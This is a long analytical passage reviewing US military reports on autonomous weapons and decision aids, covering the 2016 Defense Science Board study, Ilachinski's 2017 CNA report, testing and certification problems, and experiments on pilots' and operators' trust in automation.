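Endsley described one application in which an uncrewed aircraft would escort a fighter and carry extra weapons, which the human flight leader would aim with his own jet's sensors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Autonomous Horizons*. Suppose the escort has 40 minutes of fuel left. Most displays could show that figure. The pilot also needs to know that the escort can reach the next target but can't get home afterwards, and that it will turn back in five minutes unless he changes the plan. Without that information, he would have to do the arithmetic in the middle of a fight. The escort needs to receive his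 new goal if he gives up on the target. Endsley's *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation* also lists assigned tasks, plans and each partner's ability to perform its tasks among the things they should share.

Control would pass back and forth between airmen and the machine. Airmen would usually decide when to hand over a task, but the machine could take over in a few cases, such as when someone was about to die. Endsley called it a fundamental requirement that humans make decisions about the use of weapons, in keeping with Pentagon directives. That was arguably stricter than Directive 3000.09, which required only "appropriate" human judgement.

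Endsley described these arrangements as levels of autonomy, a concept the Board had advised the Pentagon to stop using three years earlier. She wrote that different functions could be at different levels, ranging from fully manual, through recommendations and human-on-the-loop supervision, to full autonomy. She was still defending the idea in 2018, in an article called *Level of automation forms a key aspect of autonomy design*.

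The two sides disagree less than it seems. The Board makes a strong case against giving a whole vehicle one level and treating the next level as progress, but a much weaker one against giving each function its own level at each moment, as Parasuraman and colleagues did in 2000. A pilot who shares control with an escort needs to know whether it is waiting for permission or about to act, and a level expresses that briefly. The officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to ready in 2003 lacked this information. The Board also had trouble avoiding the term. Its 2012 chapter on testing begins by explaining what must change "as the level of autonomy increases".

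### The 2016 case for speed

The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), written by a new group of advisers, urged the Pentagon to adopt autonomy faster. It argued that autonomous systems would let US forces decide and act before an enemy could respond, and that the Pentagon had to field them quickly because its rivals could buy much of the same technology.

The evidence for the second point was fairly good. American and Japanese companies had invested more than $2 billion in autonomous systems in 2014. Ninety countries operated drones, and thirty had armed drones or were developing them. The Pentagon had more than 11,000 unmanned aircraft, but people still controlled the vast majority of its unmanned systems remotely. Air Force leaders had made a similar argument when they released Endsley's vision. "If we are not leading those advances, we will be left behind," the Air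 Force secretary said in *AF releases vision for development of autonomous systems* (U.S. Air Force, 2015).

The Board's commercial examples are less persuasive as evidence that autonomy would work in war. It cited software that checks 1,200 card payments a second and identifies fraud within 10 milliseconds. Unlike mistaken artillery fire, a wrongly blocked payment can be reversed. The Board recognised part of this problem, noting that companies can often simplify a machine's surroundings, leave the hard cases to people, and operate without an enemy trying to defeat the technology.

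The Board also changed its definition of autonomy. In 2012 it had counted any capability that people delegated to a machine. In 2016 it required a system to compose and choose among courses of action. A drone that landed itself by fixed rules would therefore have been autonomous under the old definition but only automated under the new one. The newer definition is more useful, though revising it was somewhat inconsistent with the Board's earlier advice that the Pentagon stop wasting time on definitions.

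### Six barriers to trust

The Board considered trust central to whether the Pentagon would adopt autonomy more widely, and it identified six barriers:

1. **Different senses and reasoning.** A machine may find a launcher by its heat while an analyst looks for its shape, so each has trouble checking the other.
2. **Poor awareness of itself and its surroundings.** A drone may fail to detect ice on its wing, or a false GPS signal that puts it in the wrong place.
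3. **Behaviour that people cannot observe, predict, direct or audit.** A drone might turn towards a village without displaying a reason, ignore an order to stop, and leave investigators no record of why.
4. **Goals that do not match.** In some airliner accidents of the 1990s, the crew were trying to stay on the approach to the runway while the flight computer was carrying out a climb away from it.
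5. **Ineffective interfaces.** An operator may have to point and click through menus when there are only seconds to act.
6. **Learning.** A drone whose software has changed since its trials may no longer behave as it did when testers approved it.

Some of these barriers make the machine less trustworthy, while others stop people from finding out how trustworthy it is, and the two kinds need different remedies. A clearer map would not help a drone that has accepted a false GPS signal, and might make its operator more confident in the wrong position. But aboard the Vincennes the altitude data were correct, and a better display could have saved the airliner. The Board saw the need to improve both trust and trustworthiness.

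All six barriers concern the machine or its connection to the operator. None covers time pressure, such as when an operator has two minutes for each alert or a manager has cut the number of analysts. Even if every barrier were removed, people working under that pressure would still be relying on software they had no time to check.

### A new air plan every hour

The Board's most ambitious proposal for decision support was to speed up the planning that assigns aircraft to targets in an air campaign. For a large operation, as many as 50 people worked on the plan for 12 hours, and they had to finish 24 hours before the aircraft flew. The Board wanted software that would help produce a new plan within an hour of target development. It proposed spending $25 million a year, with competing teams aiming first for 12 hours, then six, then one. The final test would be at Red Flag, the Air Force's large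 combat exercise.

An enemy who knew how long American planning took could begin one operation as a decoy and switch to another once it was too late for the Americans to adapt. Planning software could keep comparing the plan with events and propose changes. Past wars were weaker evidence that such software was needed. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the slow planning process was a nuisance, but commanders worked around it by sending crews to assigned areas to attack targets as they appeared. As a result, almost 80 per cent of the targets that aircraft struck were outside the formal plan.

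Faster planning would also leave less time for checking. Fifty people have 600 hours of work between them if they plan for 12 hours, but only 50 if they plan for one. Software could do most of the calculation, but somebody would still have to catch errors, such as a bomber sent to the wrong side of a river. The Board accepted that a better tool would not be enough without changes to staffing and procedures. As stand-alone planning software, the tool would have fallen outside Directive 3000.09.

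### Fielding systems that nobody can fully test

The Board called the Pentagon's testing methods "inadequate for testing software that learns and adapts", because testers have no single correct answer to compare with such software's output, and it may behave differently a month later. The directive required testers to examine each new operating state after a change, but a learning system could produce new states after every mission.

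The Board proposed testing systems throughout their lives. Engineers would run thousands of random scenarios in simulation, then use real trials to check that the simulation was accurate, especially in extreme cases. Independent teams would attack the system as an enemy might. A second computer, like the one the Aegis system already had, could run a new function alongside the existing one, so that a crew could see what the new function would do before it controlled anything.

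These methods are sensible, but passing thousands of scenarios is weaker evidence of reliability than one might hope. If a system completes n independent random scenarios without a serious failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3/n. After 3,000 perfect runs, the rate could still be one in 1,000. A fleet flying 1,000 missions a week might then average one serious failure a week. The calculation also assumes that the simulated scenarios resemble real missions, which may not hold against an enemy that adapts, and that the software stays the same, which it does not if the system keeps learning.

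In 2012, the Board had recommended research on testing methods. The Pentagon planned to spend $149 million on autonomy research in its 2015 budget, but apparently only $9 million of that was for testing (Department of Defense briefing, 2015).

Although the Board called for speed, it considered the reforms to testing, design and training more urgent than any single programme. It suggested trying out new testing methods in logistics, because experts can readily judge a supply plan. The argument is a good one, since engineers need practice to learn how to test adaptive software, and a badly packed container does little harm.

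But the Board's earlier report, from 2012, had found that rushed deployment often left troops without spare parts or enough training to use their drones properly, which is evidence against hurrying everything. An enemy's progress makes delay more dangerous, but it isn't evidence that one's own system works. It would have made more sense to set the pace by how much harm a mistake could do, with supply software first and anything that selects targets much later. The Board's list of proposed demonstrations did not follow that order. It included both the supply software and an experimental minefield of autonomous, lethal underwater vehicles.

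## The 2017 report "AI, Robots, and Swarms" and its influence

Seven months after the Defense Science Board called for faster adoption of autonomy, the Center for Naval Analyses published *AI, Robots, and Swarms*, by Andrew Ilachinski. He had earlier written a book on simulating combat as the interaction of many simple agents, and he applied the same theory to robots. He reviewed other people's research in more than 725 footnotes and ran no experiments for the report. He then named four gaps in the Pentagon's preparations and recommended ten studies.

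Ilachinski drew part of his evidence that AI would surprise its users from the board game Go. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the 18-time world champion Lee Sedol. In *Artificial Intelligence & Autonomy*, a shorter version of the report published in October 2017, Ilachinski (2017) explained that DeepMind could not rely on brute calculation, because looking three moves ahead in Go means evaluating close to 250 trillion positions, compared with about two billion in chess. DeepMind instead trained one neural network to recognise good moves and another to recognise good positions, using about 30 million moves from human games. AlphaGo then played itself several million times. Its programmers could not say what rules it had learned, and one of its moves in the second game astonished Lee. Ilachinski thought the military would have entered the "Robotic Age" when a weapon astonished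 its operator in the same way.

The chess champion Garry Kasparov had a similar shock in 1996, when IBM's Deep Blue sacrificed a pawn in a way he found wonderfully human. In their 1997 rematch, Deep Blue made another surprising move, which one of its designers suggested fifteen years later was caused by a bug. A player cannot easily tell whether such a move is brilliant or a fault, and a commander would have the same trouble with a surprising recommendation, with less time to think about it.

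### What counted as autonomous

Ilachinski defined autonomy as the ability to choose among courses of action even in unforeseen situations, a definition that closely follows the Board's from 2016. He concluded from it that autonomous systems are "inherently, and irreducibly, artificially intelligent robots."

That conclusion is too narrow. He defined a robot as a physical system with sensors and moving parts, which excludes a program on a server that writes attack plans for a headquarters. But he also wrote that autonomy covers far more than unmanned vehicles. This broader view is more useful because a planning program can meet the rest of his definition.

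He had trouble applying his categories too. He listed the Israeli Harpy munition among weapons with a human on the loop, then three pages later called it the only operational loitering weapon with a human out of the loop. Elsewhere he wrote that no autonomous weapons existed. Each statement may be defensible under some definition, but together they leave it unclear whether Harpy was autonomous.

### Surprise in complex systems

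A complex adaptive system has many parts that respond to one another and change their behaviour as conditions change. Ant colonies are a standard example, and Ilachinski argued that autonomous drones are another. A drone's camera software might mistake the shadow of a water tower for a wall. The navigation software then plans a detour, which points the camera at the sun, and the glare makes the next image worse. Each program has handled its input as designed, but the drone is now flying over a village. With several drones, each adjusting to the others' detours, this can happen in many more ways.

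Ilachinski combined this idea with Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow classified systems by how complicated the interactions among their parts are and how tightly the parts are coupled. In a tightly coupled system, a fault spreads before anyone can contain it. Perrow thought that systems with both complicated interactions and tight coupling would inevitably have accidents, given enough time. Ilachinski put autonomous weapons in that group.

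One of Perrow's cases was the crash of a DC-10 airliner in Chicago in 1979. An engine and its mounting broke away from the wing, which made panels on the wing's front edge retract and knocked out two warning systems, including the one for a stall. A qualified crew could have handled any one of these three failures. Because the same break caused all three, they were about as likely to happen together as the break itself. Engineers who treated them as independent, each with a chance of one in 1,000, would have put the chance of all three at one in a billion.

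Ilachinski accepted that merely automated systems can also fail unexpectedly. In 2007, computers aboard a group of F-22 fighters shut down as the aircraft crossed the international date line, a problem that testing had missed. But he wrote that complex systems can behave in ways that nobody can predict "in principle" from the rules governing their parts.

He then allowed an exception for exhaustive testing, which would reveal every behaviour if there were not far too many possibilities to try. The obstacle is therefore practical, though huge. A system with 50 conditions that can each be on or off has about 1.1 quadrillion possible states. At a million tests a second, checking them all would take about 36 years. With 100 conditions, it would take about 40 quadrillion years.

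### Whether statistics can help

Even if a system is unpredictable in Ilachinski's sense, it may be possible to estimate how often it will fail without predicting its next action. Insurers can estimate how many drivers will crash next year without knowing which ones. Testers can similarly estimate a drone's failure rate, provided that the test missions resemble the real ones and the drone itself stays the same.

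However, an enemy can deliberately make the test missions unrepresentative. Ilachinski cited experiments in which a neural network labelled a picture of a panda a gibbon after researchers altered it too slightly for people to notice. In another study, networks classified, with 99.99 per cent confidence, images that meant nothing to people. Suppose a pattern of stripes makes a classifier overlook a rocket launcher, and appears by chance in one test scene in 10,000. An enemy who found the pattern could paint it on every launcher, but testers who ran 10,000 random scenes would still have a 37 per cent chance of never seeing it.

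Statistical testing therefore gives useful assurance about common faults in familiar conditions, but much less about faults that an opponent is looking for. This is a good reason to distrust a single overall failure rate, but failure rates are still worth measuring, and Ilachinski did not suggest otherwise. He called for new ways of assessing risk and described several that a Pentagon working group had set out in a 2015 memo.

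The most promising of these is a run-time monitor, a simple program that watches a complicated one and intervenes if it is about to cross a fixed limit. Testers who cannot predict a drone's route might still verify a monitor that disarms its weapon outside a ten-kilometre square. But the monitor could only enforce limits that someone had managed to write down, so it would not help anyone decide whether a truck inside the square was a launcher or was carrying pipes.

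### Trust that changes with experience

Ilachinski took his definition of trust from Lee and See, who treated it as an attitude. He stressed that trust depends on how an operator perceives the machine's pattern of behaviour and is not a trait of the machine, so two people can trust the same drone to different degrees. He thought trust could not be measured absolutely, and that analysts could only describe how it had changed from its starting level or compare how far an operator trusted two systems for the same task.

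On this account, trust in a machine develops while an operator trains and works with it, not when the machine passes a threshold. That trust comes partly from measurements and partly from personal judgement, and it can weaken. For example, an operator who has used a target classifier for a year may have learned to check its labels carefully at dusk. If she leaves, her replacement lacks that experience and may trust the same classifier too much in poor light. If she stays and the developers update the software, her experience with the old version may mislead her.

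Ilachinski also cited research suggesting that people are less forgiving of machines than of one another. A colleague who quickly admits and explains a mistake may regain people's trust, but a machine that does the same does not. Designers therefore cannot assume that adding explanations to a system will repair trust after a bad failure.

His list of nine "dimensions" of trust is less helpful because it mixes trust with trustworthiness. How competent the operator believes the machine to be does concern trust, but the false-alarm rate, reliability and robustness belong to trustworthiness, since testers can measure them without asking an operator. He also wrote that too much trust can lead to "abuse" of a system, which Parasuraman and Riley had called misuse.

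The confusion affects his argument about certification. He said a key reason autonomy is so hard to certify is that trust "cannot be easily mathematized". But a testing authority can certify how the machine performs in stated conditions, and check separately whether crews rely on it sensibly. Both jobs are difficult, but only the second requires measuring trust.

### Why one certificate is not enough

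Engineers often plan large systems with a V-shaped diagram. They set requirements and design the parts down the left side, then assemble the parts and test them against those requirements up the right. The method assumes that engineers know near the beginning everything they will need to test at the end. This assumption fails for an autonomous system even before it enters service, because the system is supposed to handle situations that nobody specified.

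A system that learns is also difficult to certify, because it keeps changing after the final test. Ilachinski concluded that a single "check the box" period would not be enough. The system would need periodic retesting and recertification, at intervals that depended on its history and mission experience. He admitted that nobody had yet worked out how to set those intervals.

This reasoning is sound for a system that learns in the field. A test in January is evidence only about the January software, which will have changed by June. An army could avoid much of the problem by freezing the software and testing each update before release, though the system would then improve more slowly. It would still need to do some retesting, because a classifier that passed its tests in a desert might do badly in a forest with the same code.

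Directive 3000.09 already required new tests after any change to a weapon. Ilachinski usefully added the system's experience as a reason for retesting, even if the developers had not changed it. Fixed dates would be a poor guide, since a drone that has spent a year in a hangar needs retesting less than one that has flown 200 missions in a new country.

Retesting could also be very expensive. Ilachinski cited an estimate that testing critical software for conventional systems costs seven times as much as developing it, and he expected the ratio to be at least as high for autonomous systems. At that ratio, software that cost $10 million to develop would need $70 million of testing, and each complete retest would add another $70 million. The 2015 working group wanted testers to save and reuse evidence from every stage, from the first computer models onward. But it also warned that evidence from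 one autonomous system might not apply to a similar one. After every change, someone would have to decide which earlier results were still valid.

### A slow buyer and a fast-moving technology

Private companies were developing much of the technology, and the Pentagon was slow to buy new systems. Ilachinski reported an average of 91 months between the start of the study that compares possible solutions and the first usable system, and 81 months for information technology programmes. In roughly the same period, commercial researchers went from early experiments with deep learning on graphics processors to beating Lee Sedol at Go.

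The comparison is somewhat unfair. AlphaGo only had to play Go, while a weapon needs factories, spare parts and trained crews. The commercial researchers took about seven years, only slightly less than 91 months. And the Pentagon averages came from a 2009 Defense Science Board report, so they were already old when Ilachinski used them.

His case is stronger if the main problem is that the Pentagon sets many requirements near the start of a programme. He put a cycle of technological change at about two years and the rotation of personnel at three. A 91-month programme would therefore last through almost four technology cycles and about two and a half staff rotations. The people who received the system might be using old technology to meet a need that staff had identified two rotations earlier.

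Ilachinski noted that the Pentagon had revised its acquisition rules in 2015 to include several models for software and one for urgent purchases. None dealt with the special difficulties of testing autonomy. He was sympathetic to a proposal from the Center for a New American Security for an additional route, in which the Pentagon would find promising technology through competitions and wargames, build a few prototypes and then decide what to buy in quantity.

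"AI, Robots, and Swarms" calls for the Pentagon to buy faster and test more, which is hard to do with the same staff. It proposes moving much of the testing earlier, so that engineers check each part while they can still change it cheaply. That should reduce delays at the end of a programme, but it does not help with a system that must be retested every few months in service.

### The four gaps

Ilachinski summarised the Pentagon's problems as four gaps:

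| Gap | His complaint | How well it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | Commercial AI advances faster than the Pentagon can buy it | Well, although the averages were old |
| Unpredictability | Testing methods do not suit systems that adapt and interact | Very well for systems that learn; "in principle" overstates it |
| Shared framework | Specialists lack an agreed way to describe autonomy, or the part trust plays in using it | Well |
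| Readiness for missions | Buyers get AI too late, and designers work apart from the people who plan its use | Well, but the first half repeats the gap in pace |

In October, Ilachinski reduced the fourth gap to the separation between design and operational planning, which removed the repetition. He thought planners were treating robots as replacements for crewed vehicles and so accepting limits that apply only to human crews. For example, a planner might schedule a drone's patrol to match the length of a pilot's shift.

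The third gap concerned how to measure autonomy. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had tried to score unmanned systems on three scales: the complexity of the mission, the complexity of the surroundings and independence from a human operator. With ten steps on each scale, there were 1,000 possible combinations, and nobody had an objective way to turn a combination into one level. The scheme was also built on the assumption that more autonomy was better, but Ilachinski pointed out that a bomb-disposal team might prefer a robot that a person steers throughout. After more than a decade, work on the scheme had nearly stopped.

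He also complained that the Board had offered only a "tepid" definition of trust in 2016 and little guidance on applying it. His own account of how trust develops was better than the Board's, but it gave commanders no way to tell whether a particular crew trusted a particular drone too much.

### A mistake about Directive 3000.09

According to the executive summary, Directive 3000.09 "expressly prohibits" the use of lethal fully autonomous weapons. Ilachinski repeated this claim twice in the main text. It was wrong, because the 2012 directive required senior approval for such weapons rather than banning them.

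Ilachinski quoted this clause near the end of the report, called it "a subtle caveat", and conceded that developing lethal autonomous weapons was "not strictly forbidden." His summary should have said so, because many officials read only the summary of a report of more than 200 pages.

The error also weakens Ilachinski's own case. A ban would have left the Pentagon with little urgent need for a way to certify these weapons. Because the Pentagon could approve them, the officials reviewing them needed good evidence about how they would behave, so his doubts about testing apply directly to the senior review that his summary left out.

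### What came from the report, and what only resembles it

The Center for Naval Analyses continued to work on the subject. Larry Lewis's *AI and Autonomy in War* (2018) focused on the risks of using these technologies in combat and on ways to reduce those risks. In 2021 the Center published *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, which gathered 565 risk elements and sorted them into 13 categories. It was meant to help turn policies and ethical principles into requirements engineers could use.

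The list of 565 risk elements is close to what Ilachinski had asked for, since he had complained that setting a policy is different from finding methods that satisfy it. His report probably had some influence on the list, because both came from the same institution. But the compilers drew on hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons, so no single report deserves much of the credit. The list also differs from the framework he wanted, which would have connected theory, design, testing and operations.

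The report's influence on the Pentagon's AI principles is harder to judge. Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted the five principles in February 2020, following recommendations from the Defense Innovation Board, another advisory body. They require military AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Reliable systems must have well-defined uses and be tested for those uses "across their entire life-cycles", and governable systems must allow people to switch them off if they behave in unintended ways.

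The principle of testing throughout a system's life resembles Ilachinski's periodic recertification, but common sources explain the resemblance better than his report's influence does. The 2015 working group had already recommended spreading tests across development, and the Defense Science Board had proposed in 2016 that they continue in service. Ilachinski cited both, and the principle could have come from either one or from ordinary software engineering. The five principles do not include his more distinctive proposal, that a system's experience should determine when to retest it.

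The clearest link between Britain and the report is Ilachinski's quotation of a 2011 Ministry of Defence note, which treated a system as merely automated if it followed a set of rules and lacked a human level of situational understanding. By that standard, hardly any weapon would have counted as autonomous. The Ministry's 2022 AI principles, published in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, include reliability and human understanding of AI systems, but these concerns were so widespread by then that their inclusion is not evidence of Ilachinski's influence.

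The Pentagon reissued Directive 3000.09 in January 2023, keeping the senior review and adding the 2020 principles to the requirements. The new wording is more cautious about what testing can establish, which addresses one of Ilachinski's objections, that no one can guarantee the behaviour of a system with too many states to test. This is weak evidence that the drafters relied on him, because anyone who understood testing could have made the same correction.

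The presidential memorandum of June 2026 allowed 90 days for an update to the directive, and that period ended on 3 September. The 2023 text applies until a revised one takes effect. The parts of any revision that would matter for Ilachinski's argument are the rules on retesting and the evidence that senior officials must see before they approve a weapon.

### The ten recommended studies

Ilachinski addressed his ten recommendations mainly to operational analysts, and nobody was required to carry them out. In four of them, he asks only that somebody "explore" a subject, so almost any serious study would partly satisfy those four.

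He was unsure whether the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, the Pentagon's new office in Silicon Valley, would survive the change of administration in 2017. It did, and in 2018 the Pentagon made it permanent and dropped "Experimental" from its name. So the link he wanted with private companies exists, although officials and investors have run it more than analysts have.

"AI, Robots, and Swarms" supported its recommendation on human-machine teams with an encouraging example from chess. In a 2005 tournament that allowed computer help, two amateurs using three ordinary computers beat grandmasters who had stronger machines. Garry Kasparov credited the amateurs' better process for working with their computers. Soldiers may be able to learn such a process too, but they rarely have a chess player's complete view of the situation and may not know whether a vehicle is civilian.

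Ilachinski observed that autonomy could both help and harm cyber security. A drone that can finish its mission alone is less vulnerable to jamming, but malicious software inside it may be harder to detect. DARPA has since funded research on protecting machine learning from deception, which covers part of the problem. RAND used a wargame in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) to study how autonomous systems might affect a crisis. In December 2024 the Pentagon issued a manual on the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

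By December 2026, one recommendation had been largely met, eight partly and one not at all:

| Recommended study | What followed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Connect the Pentagon with commercial researchers | A permanent Defense Innovation Unit | Carried out |
| 2. Develop a useful framework for autonomy | A catalogue of risks, but continuing disputes over basic definitions | Not carried out |
| 3. Develop measures of effectiveness and performance | Workload measurements in the OFFSET swarm trials, but little on how well operators judge targets | Partly |
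| 4. Use new kinds of modelling and simulation | Simulated robots alongside real ones in OFFSET | Partly |
| 5. Use wargames to develop ways of operating | RAND's crisis game, which was more about escalation than tactics | Partly |
| 6. Create testing standards for autonomy | The 2024 manual, followed by deep staff cuts | Partly |
| 7. Study how people and machines work together | OFFSET and experiments on trust | Partly |
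| 8. Fit autonomous systems into existing forces | New drone units and courses, but Replicator's drones arrived without new doctrine | Partly |
| 9. Study the cyber risks | DARPA's research on deception | Partly |
| 10. Study the operational effects of ethical concerns | The Center's later risk studies, with less on how a ban would affect missions | Partly |

The result for testing standards is the most worrying, because the second gap and the argument for recertification depend on those standards. The Pentagon wrote instructions for testing autonomous systems in 2024, then ordered the deep cut to its testing office in 2025. Periodic retesting needs more testers than certifying a system once, and the cut left far fewer people to do it.

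## Measuring trust in pilots, operators and officers, 2013 to 2026

Ilachinski doubted that anyone could measure trust in absolute terms, but researchers working for the American and British armed forces have tried, with fighter pilots, military cadets, senior officers and thousands of civilians. Their conclusions depend a good deal on what they chose to record. For example, a pilot might rate a system highly, ignore its advice and stay calm, so a researcher could find evidence both that the pilot trusts the system and that the pilot doesn't.

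### Four kinds of measurement

| Method | What researchers record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Ratings, often on a five-point scale | The attitudes of thousands of people, cheaply | Whether people would act on those attitudes |
| Interview | Reasons, in people's own words | Why they accept or reject a system | Whether they really know their own reasons |
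| Behaviour | Whether people follow advice, check it or switch the machine off | Reliance, including on bad advice | Why they did it |
| Physiological signals | Brain activity, gaze, heart rate | Changes from second to second, without interrupting the task | Whether a change comes from distrust, effort or fear |

General questionnaires about trust in machines leave out much of what worries soldiers about weapons, so Army researchers have written new questions for armed autonomous systems. Because a rating given after landing combines the good and bad parts of a flight, some researchers ask pilots to rate their trust with a single number at several points during a mission. A rise on one scale may mean something quite different from a rise on another, and Konaev and colleagues cite a review of the field that found an "urgent need" to deal with differences among the measures in use.

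Behaviour is most informative when researchers control whether the machine is right, because they can then count correct acceptances and correct rejections separately. Suppose an aid recommends one of two plans and is right in 15 of 24 cases. Someone who accepts all its advice gets 15 cases right without thinking, and someone who rejects it all gets nine. A display that only makes people more likely to accept advice will increase correct acceptances and reduce correct rejections. If both increase, the display is helping people tell good advice from bad.

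### An F-16 that pulls up by itself

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged jet into terrain, for instance after losing consciousness in a tight turn. The software continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow in an emergency climb and compares it with a stored terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity and then returns control to the pilot.

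The engineers behind Auto-GCAS, which automatically pulls a jet up to stop it hitting the ground, had to decide how long the system should wait. A jet diving at 45 degrees and 200 metres a second needs roughly 300 metres of height to pull out, and loses another 140 metres for every second before it starts. Software that stepped in at 1,000 metres would be very safe, but would interrupt dives that pilots complete routinely. At 350 metres it would interrupt hardly any conscious pilots, but the margin would be only about a third of a second. Auto-GCAS waits until nearly the last moment, by which time a pilot who intended to pull up would usually have done so.

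Engineers had been developing the system since at least 1983, and pilots fiercely resisted it, according to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides for air-safety investigators. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2016) studied why test pilots came to trust it. The important factors included an algorithm that avoided needless interventions, pull-ups that resembled a pilot's own, and training that demonstrated its reliability. These correspond fairly well to performance and process, two of Lee and See's three bases of trust. Air University's *Performance wing team researches human-machine trust* reports that Joseph Lyons, who led much of this research for the Air Force Research Laboratory, also thought it mattered that the system "does not interfere very often".

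Needless interventions matter so much because real emergencies are rare. Suppose one sortie in 100,000 would end in a crash without the system, and the system pulls up wrongly on one sortie in 1,000. There would be about 100 false interventions for every aircraft saved. A pilot flying 200 sorties a year would experience a false intervention about every five years and would probably never experience a real one. Because that pilot would see only the system's mistakes, the evidence in its favour has to come from stories and recordings of other pilots' escapes.

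The system made its first operational save of an F-16 in Syria, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*. The ASASI slides, which the Air Force cleared for release in May 2017, list four confirmed saves. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, later said the system had saved more than ten pilots. These counts are unusually good evidence of trustworthiness, because flight data can show that an aircraft would have crashed. They provide little evidence of trust, since an unconscious pilot isn't deciding to accept help. Whether pilots leave the system switched on would be a better measure of their reliance on it.

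### What 166 fighter pilots said about a robotic wingman

Air Force researchers interviewed 131 F-16 pilots and 35 F-22 pilots about ground-collision avoidance and then about two systems not yet in service. One would prevent collisions between aircraft. The other was an autonomous wingman, an uncrewed jet that would fly itself and take orders from the pilot leading the formation. The pilots read a short description of each and named the biggest barrier to trusting it.

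The pilots generally thought well of ground-collision avoidance, but they worried that the proposed air-collision system would push them away from another aircraft when they needed to be close to it, for example to inspect battle damage or practise dogfighting. F-22 pilots feared that an enemy could gain an advantage from this. Other doubts concerned the data links between aircraft and whether an automatic manoeuvre in tight formation might steer one jet into another.

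Pilots had broader concerns about the wingman. The most prominent was workload, because an already busy pilot would also have to direct another aircraft. Pilots also disliked having no human in its cockpit to make decisions and doubted that it could adapt to unforeseen events. Some mentioned the risk that it would be hacked or fly into them. But they saw advantages in sending it against the most dangerous targets, or having it carry extra weapons and jam enemy missile batteries.

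Because the interviewers asked for the biggest barrier to trust, the answers don't measure how many pilots would have refused to fly with a robotic wingman. The pilots were also judging a written description, and real footage may have much stronger effects. After the interviews, an expert showed some pilots a video of the air-collision system working in a close, high-speed pass, and their trust seemed to rise almost at once. The researchers recommended videos for training but warned that videos could create too much trust, and wanted pilots to see failures as well. Showing failures is sensible because one successful pass is weak evidence about a system that has to work nearly every time.

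### Air Combat Evolution

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which began in 2019, tried to measure pilots' trust while they were in the air. In a simulated contest in August 2020, a program by Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot by five fights to none. This showed that software could win a simulated dogfight under the contest's rules, but not that a pilot would let it fly while the pilot did something else.

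Researchers at the University of Iowa fitted L-29 training jets with sensors that recorded the pilot's physical responses. For the early flights, they planned to have software generate the manoeuvres and a safety pilot in the front seat carry them out by hand. To the pilot in the back, the AI would seem to be flying. This would let the researchers study reactions to an AI's flying before an AI controlled the jet.

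The back-seat pilot also had to manage a wider battle. If he kept looking up to check on the dogfight, the reason might be distrust, curiosity, nausea or training, since fighter pilots learn to keep looking around. Gaze is a more useful measure of trust when researchers compare one pilot's gaze at different times, for instance before and after the software makes a bad turn.

In September 2023, AI software flew a modified F-16, the X-62A, in dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A did not have to take over. That is encouraging evidence about the software but weaker evidence about trust, because a safety pilot's job is to watch closely and intervene only if something goes wrong. A pilot who feels free to work on another task trusts the software in a way that a safety pilot does not need to. When DARPA announced the flights in April 2024, it concentrated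 on safety and on how quickly engineers could change the software.

### Showing the plan, the reasons and the uncertainty

In *Humans and Autonomy*, Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017) of the Army Research Laboratory describe experiments on how much an aid should explain. They distinguish three levels of transparency. At level 1, the aid displays its plan. Level 2 adds its reasoning, and level 3 adds the outcome it predicts. Suppose an unknown boat approaches a coastal base. A level 1 display might recommend sending a drone and a patrol boat. Level 2 would add that the drone is the closest one and has an infrared camera, and level 3 would add that it should arrive in six minutes. The display might also warn that wind makes this estimate uncertain.

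In an experiment by Mercado and colleagues, participants defended a simulated base with air, ground and sea robots. They completed 24 scenarios, eight at each level of the decision aid's transparency. In each scenario, the aid offered two plans and recommended plan A. Participants then received alerts with further information, which supported plan A in 63 per cent of the scenarios and plan B in the rest.

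When the display showed the aid's reasoning, people wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected its preferred plan less often. Showing predicted outcomes also raised their ratings of trust. The extra information did not increase their workload or slow them down, although earlier research had suggested that it would.

The level 3 display in that experiment combined predictions with uncertainty, so Stowers and colleagues separated the two in a second experiment. Adding uncertainty improved decisions, mostly through more correct rejections, and correct acceptances followed the same trend. Trust ratings did not rise significantly, so measuring them alone would have missed the improvement, even though it was the kind that calibrated trust should produce.

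Results with other machines were less consistent. For a small robot accompanying an infantry squad, explanations of its reasoning increased trust, but adding information about uncertainty did not. In simulated convoys, short written explanations reduced misuse of a route-planning aid, while superfluous ones hurt performance. Barnes and colleagues concluded that researchers still needed to learn where displays of uncertainty help. Their account omits the number of participants in the two base-defence experiments, so readers cannot judge from it how precise the results are.

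A bigger limitation is that the alerts gave participants the information they needed to see that the plan the aid ranked first was wrong, and the better displays helped them use it. An officer reviewing a proposed strike may have no such information. If a classifier has mislabelled a lorry as a launcher, a clear explanation of the plan to destroy it could make the officer more likely to accept the mistake.

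### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; final journal version 2024) tested whether people who know more about AI rely on it differently. Its survey covered 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

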